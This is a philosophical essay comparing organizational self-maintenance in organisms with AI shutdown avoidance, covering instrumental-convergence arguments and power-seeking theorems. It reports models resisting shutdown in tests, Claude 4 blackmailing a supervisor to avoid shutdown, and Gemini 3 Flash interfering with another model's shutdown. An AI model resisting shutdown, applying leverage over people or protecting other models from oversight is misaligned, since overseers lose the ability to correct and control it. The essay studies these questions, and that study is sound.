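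On organizational theories, AI agents come closest to maintaining themselves through habits. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a self-sustaining network of habits, and not only a metabolism, can give a system an identity and norms. In Park's town, a resident called Eddy makes music, remembers doing so, concludes that he likes music and plans to make more. The program gives older memories less weight, so such an interest could fade if he stopped acting on it. Eddy is a poor example, though, because his designers wrote the love of music into his initial description, which would keep bringing it back. A better example would be an interest that an agent picked up by chance and that lasted only because the agent kept acting on it. People would still have to maintain the model and the memory program that turned old memories into new actions.

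## Is an AI system that avoids shutdown preserving itself in the organizational sense?

An AI agent that depends on people to maintain it might still act to stop them from switching it off, and some language models did so in tests in 2025 and 2026. People call this self-preservation, and they use the same word when a bacterium repairs its membrane.

The bacterium's self-preservation is constitutive because without this activity it would not exist as the system it is. A program that pursues a goal may avoid shutdown only because it cannot reach the goal while it is off, in which case its self-preservation is instrumental. Even when nothing threatens it, the bacterium is precarious and has to keep rebuilding itself or it will run down, whereas the program's files stay on the disk without any such activity.

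### Why a chess robot would avoid being unplugged

The instrumental argument owes much to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. His standard example, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that chooses whatever leads to the most wins will try to stay plugged in, even though survival is not part of its goal.

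In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that some means, such as staying in existence, would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the conclusion does not follow. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may likewise find that staying switched on serves one goal but conflicts with another.

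Whether an agent avoids shutdown depends heavily on its goal. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it works, for up to 10 steps, and its operators plan to shut it down after step 4. It ends with 4 points if it lets them and 10 if it avoids shutdown, so it will avoid shutdown if doing so loses it fewer than 6 points. If its attempt would work only half the time, the expected gain is 3 points, and it will try only if trying loses it fewer than 3. If disobeying the operators took 8 points off its score, it would let them shut it down, because avoiding shutdown would leave it with 2 points rather than 4.

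If that penalty is removed and an early shutdown earns the agent 7 points, being shut down after step 4 gives it 4 + 7 = 11, against 10 for working to the end. The agent now prefers shutdown, and would have a reason to press the button itself if nobody came to switch it off.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result of this kind, which Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The proof rests on six assumptions, including that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, apart from the effects of doing so. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to stop people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed.

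Changing one number in the goal therefore turns an agent that avoids shutdown into one that seeks it, while its program and hardware stay the same. No comparable change would let a bacterium survive without its membrane.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

If everything depends on the goal, we might ask how many goals favour staying on. Alexander Turner (not the Turner who wrote about specifications), Smith and colleagues (2019) give a mathematical answer in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. They say that an action tends to be optimal if it is best for most reward functions. To define "most", they take any reward function, list every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, and count how many of these favour each action.

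Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states, A, B or Off, and cannot leave Off once it is there. Each state gets a different reward, 3, 2 or 1, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Off gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments, so in the other four the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. This majority grows with the number of alternatives to Off. If there are *n* alternatives and all the rewards differ, shutdown is best in only one out of every *n* + 1 assignments.

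Turner and colleagues also define power, roughly, as the reward an agent could obtain from a state, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in Off gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states gets the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. In this sense, staying on gives an agent more power than shutting down.

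These theorems concern optimal behaviour, which real systems rarely achieve. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the result to systems that learn, under some simplifying assumptions. Many goals can fit an agent's behaviour in training, and a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of them would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Both results count rearranged goals as if each were equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so an agent's goal is not chosen at random. Thorstad challenges the counting with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single Off state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Because Dreamland has so many states, the same counting method implies that most goals now favour going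 there. If we accept this, we can prevent agents from doing harm by adding a Dreamland to their options. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states.

I find the organizational question easier to settle than this dispute.

In the model, Off is a state like any other. The agent stays there forever and keeps collecting whatever reward the state carries. Nothing in the model wears out, and the agent needs to do nothing to keep existing. The theorems are about keeping options open, not self-maintenance, so even if all their assumptions held, they would establish only instrumental self-preservation.

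### Tests of shutdown resistance

Thorstad describes the most thorough test so far, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran. They gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

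A clearer instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When Grok 4 was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, the rate was still 67 percent. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2 percent.

The simplest explanation is a conflict between instructions. Shutdown would interrupt the task the models had been given, so they were in much the same position as the agent with six points still to earn. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setting. They concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and its resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, resistance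 also disappeared when the researchers added that the models would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. This would have given a model that valued its own existence more reason to resist. But these models also had clear instructions to comply, which could have outweighed a weak preference for survival.

Training may also contribute. Companies reward models for finishing long tasks, and a model that has learned to work around errors and interruptions might treat a shutdown script as another obstacle. It would then resist out of something like habit, without reasoning that it must stay on to reach its goal. The published rates of shutdown resistance do not distinguish this from instrumental reasoning.

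The behavior of models in Anthropic's 2025 tests is harder to explain by an unfinished task. In one test, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it tried to blackmail him into cancelling the plan. A forum post, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, notes that models sometimes tried blackmail when the only threat was replacement, and that explicit safety warnings did not reliably stop them. This is some evidence that the models prefer to stay in operation. However, the post also reports that in simple scenarios models complied with shutdown every time when their instructions did not conflict.

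Some models also protect other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a model with which it had had good interactions. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves when prompts did not stress the importance of their goals. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz prompts did not stress goals either, so conflicting instructions are a less likely explanation for these results. Protecting another model is not self-preservation in either sense, unless the protector needs that model for something. It looks more like the loyalty between colleagues described in the human writing that models are trained on.

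### Agents that can run out of energy

The simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami 2025) is closer to an organism's situation. Language models controlled characters on a 30-by-30 grid. A character used 2 units of energy when it moved and 1 when it stayed still, gained 50 when it reached a food source, and died when it ran out. The prompt included these rules and the options to share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy, but it contained no instruction to survive.

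In one experiment, two characters started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other character in 83.3 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50 percent. Five of the eight models never attacked, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials. Every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had about six trials, too few for the exact percentages to mean much.

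In another experiment, the models had to fetch treasure beyond a poison zone, and the prompt included a warning that stepping into the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o went for the treasure in every trial with a safe path but in only a third of the trials with poison. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as putting survival before the task. But the models that always entered the poison, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, got only about half as far as they did on the safe path, presumably because they died on the way. Dying also lost them the treasure, so there was no good reason to enter the poison even if the treasure was the only goal.

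Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to training on human text, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. Their own results support this. When an added sentence told GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 percent. They take the drop as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct, but it seems more likely that the sentence changed the kind of story the model was continuing, since the rules about energy and death were the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with and without the sentence, so such imitation may not explain every model's behaviour.

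A starving bacterium breaks down because it can no longer rebuild itself, and on the organizational account this is the most important feature of starvation. The simulation lacks this feature, because when a character starves, the program only removes it from the grid and stops prompting the model for its moves. The model's weights don't change, and the same model can control another character a moment later.

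### What would the system protect?

We can test why a system avoids shutdown by changing its goal. If the agent stops resisting once its task is complete, or starts seeking shutdown when shutdown serves its goal, its self-preservation was instrumental. We can also ask whether it protects the running process, its weights or its goal, because it could preserve one without the others. The table shows what three agents would do if each had only the goal at the top of its column.

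| Proposal | Goal: get the work done | Goal: keep its weights unchanged | Goal: keep this process running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the process and let an identical copy finish the work | Accept | Accept | Resist |
| Delete every copy once the work is done | Accept | Resist | Resist |
| Keep the process running but retrain it for different work | Resist | Resist | Accept |

Real agents might be harder to classify. Omohundro expects his chess robot to resist attempts to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. But it might accept the change if the alternative were shutdown, since some chess is better than none. He also thinks that an agent with many copies would usually still protect itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs. An agent that only wanted the work done might therefore resist handing it to a copy it did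 not trust.

None of these answers would reveal constitutive self-preservation. To test for it, we would have to stop the activity that supposedly maintains the system and see whether the system breaks down. A bacterium falls apart if we stop its metabolism at its normal working temperature, but a language model doesn't break down if we prevent it from resisting shutdown and leave it running.

Animals maintain themselves partly by avoiding outside threats. A deer's legs have a function partly because running from wolves helps keep the deer alive. An AI agent that avoided deletion would likewise help keep itself in existence, and so would meet the first of the three conditions, which requires only a contribution to the system's maintenance. But the deer's body also grew its legs and keeps them alive, whereas the agent neither makes nor maintains the weights and chips it uses to avoid deletion.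 It would still depend on people to maintain it afterward.

### Survival as a final goal

The self-preservation discussed so far is instrumental, because the agent avoids shutdown only to achieve something else. Training could also make staying on a goal in itself. If engineers rewarded an agent for every step it stayed on, whether or not it did any work, it could learn to avoid shutdown even with nothing left to do. A model might also acquire such a goal from human text without anyone intending it.

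The goal of staying on would not be constitutive either. Engineers could retrain the agent to value being off, and it would still exist, ready to run, just as the robot with a badly chosen set point still exists after draining its battery. The goal determines what the agent does, but having it does not produce or repair any part of the agent.

Constitutive self-preservation does not require a goal of survival. We can say that a bacterium preserves itself in this sense without supposing that it has a view about its own future. An agent that rebuilt its own parts and also valued avoiding shutdown would have both kinds of self-preservation, but acquiring that value would not give it the ability to rebuild itself.

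### Which kind is more dangerous?

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that people worry too much about very intelligent machines and too little about machines that live like organisms. He says that intelligence alone does not motivate anything, and that current AI systems pursue goals that others assign. Organisms work first to maintain themselves, and bacteria and slime moulds did so long before anything could think. In 1998 researchers described a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Hossaini thinks such a robot could spread like zebra mussels and do great harm, without being clever, if it could also make its own replacements.

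He therefore recommends engineering standards that would stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment, audits of energy use in digital networks to detect self-maintaining systems, and containment methods borrowed from epidemiology. He also proposes searching the internet for such systems, as astronomers search for alien radio signals.

Hossaini is right that a self-reproducing machine would not need intelligence to be dangerous. The claim that such machines are the nearer danger is less convincing, because no existing robot comes close to making its own motors and circuits. Language models already resist shutdown in some tests, and they do so without anything like a metabolism.

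Instrumental self-preservation can matter without any intrinsic norms. Omohundro's chess robot gets its goal entirely from its designers, but it would still have a reason to stop them from unplugging it. How much harm it did would depend on its abilities, what else it valued and how much it stood to gain. Thorstad points out that the shutdown tests involved no serious harm, so they are weak evidence of whether a system would resist when the stakes were catastrophic. Learning that a system does not maintain itself would not remove this uncertainty, which concerns the system's goals and abilities.

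Hossaini's proposed standards would also exclude this kind of system. They would cover Schwitzgebel's solar-powered robot, which falls apart without electricity, but not a program that runs on power from its operators' data centre and stops them from switching it off.
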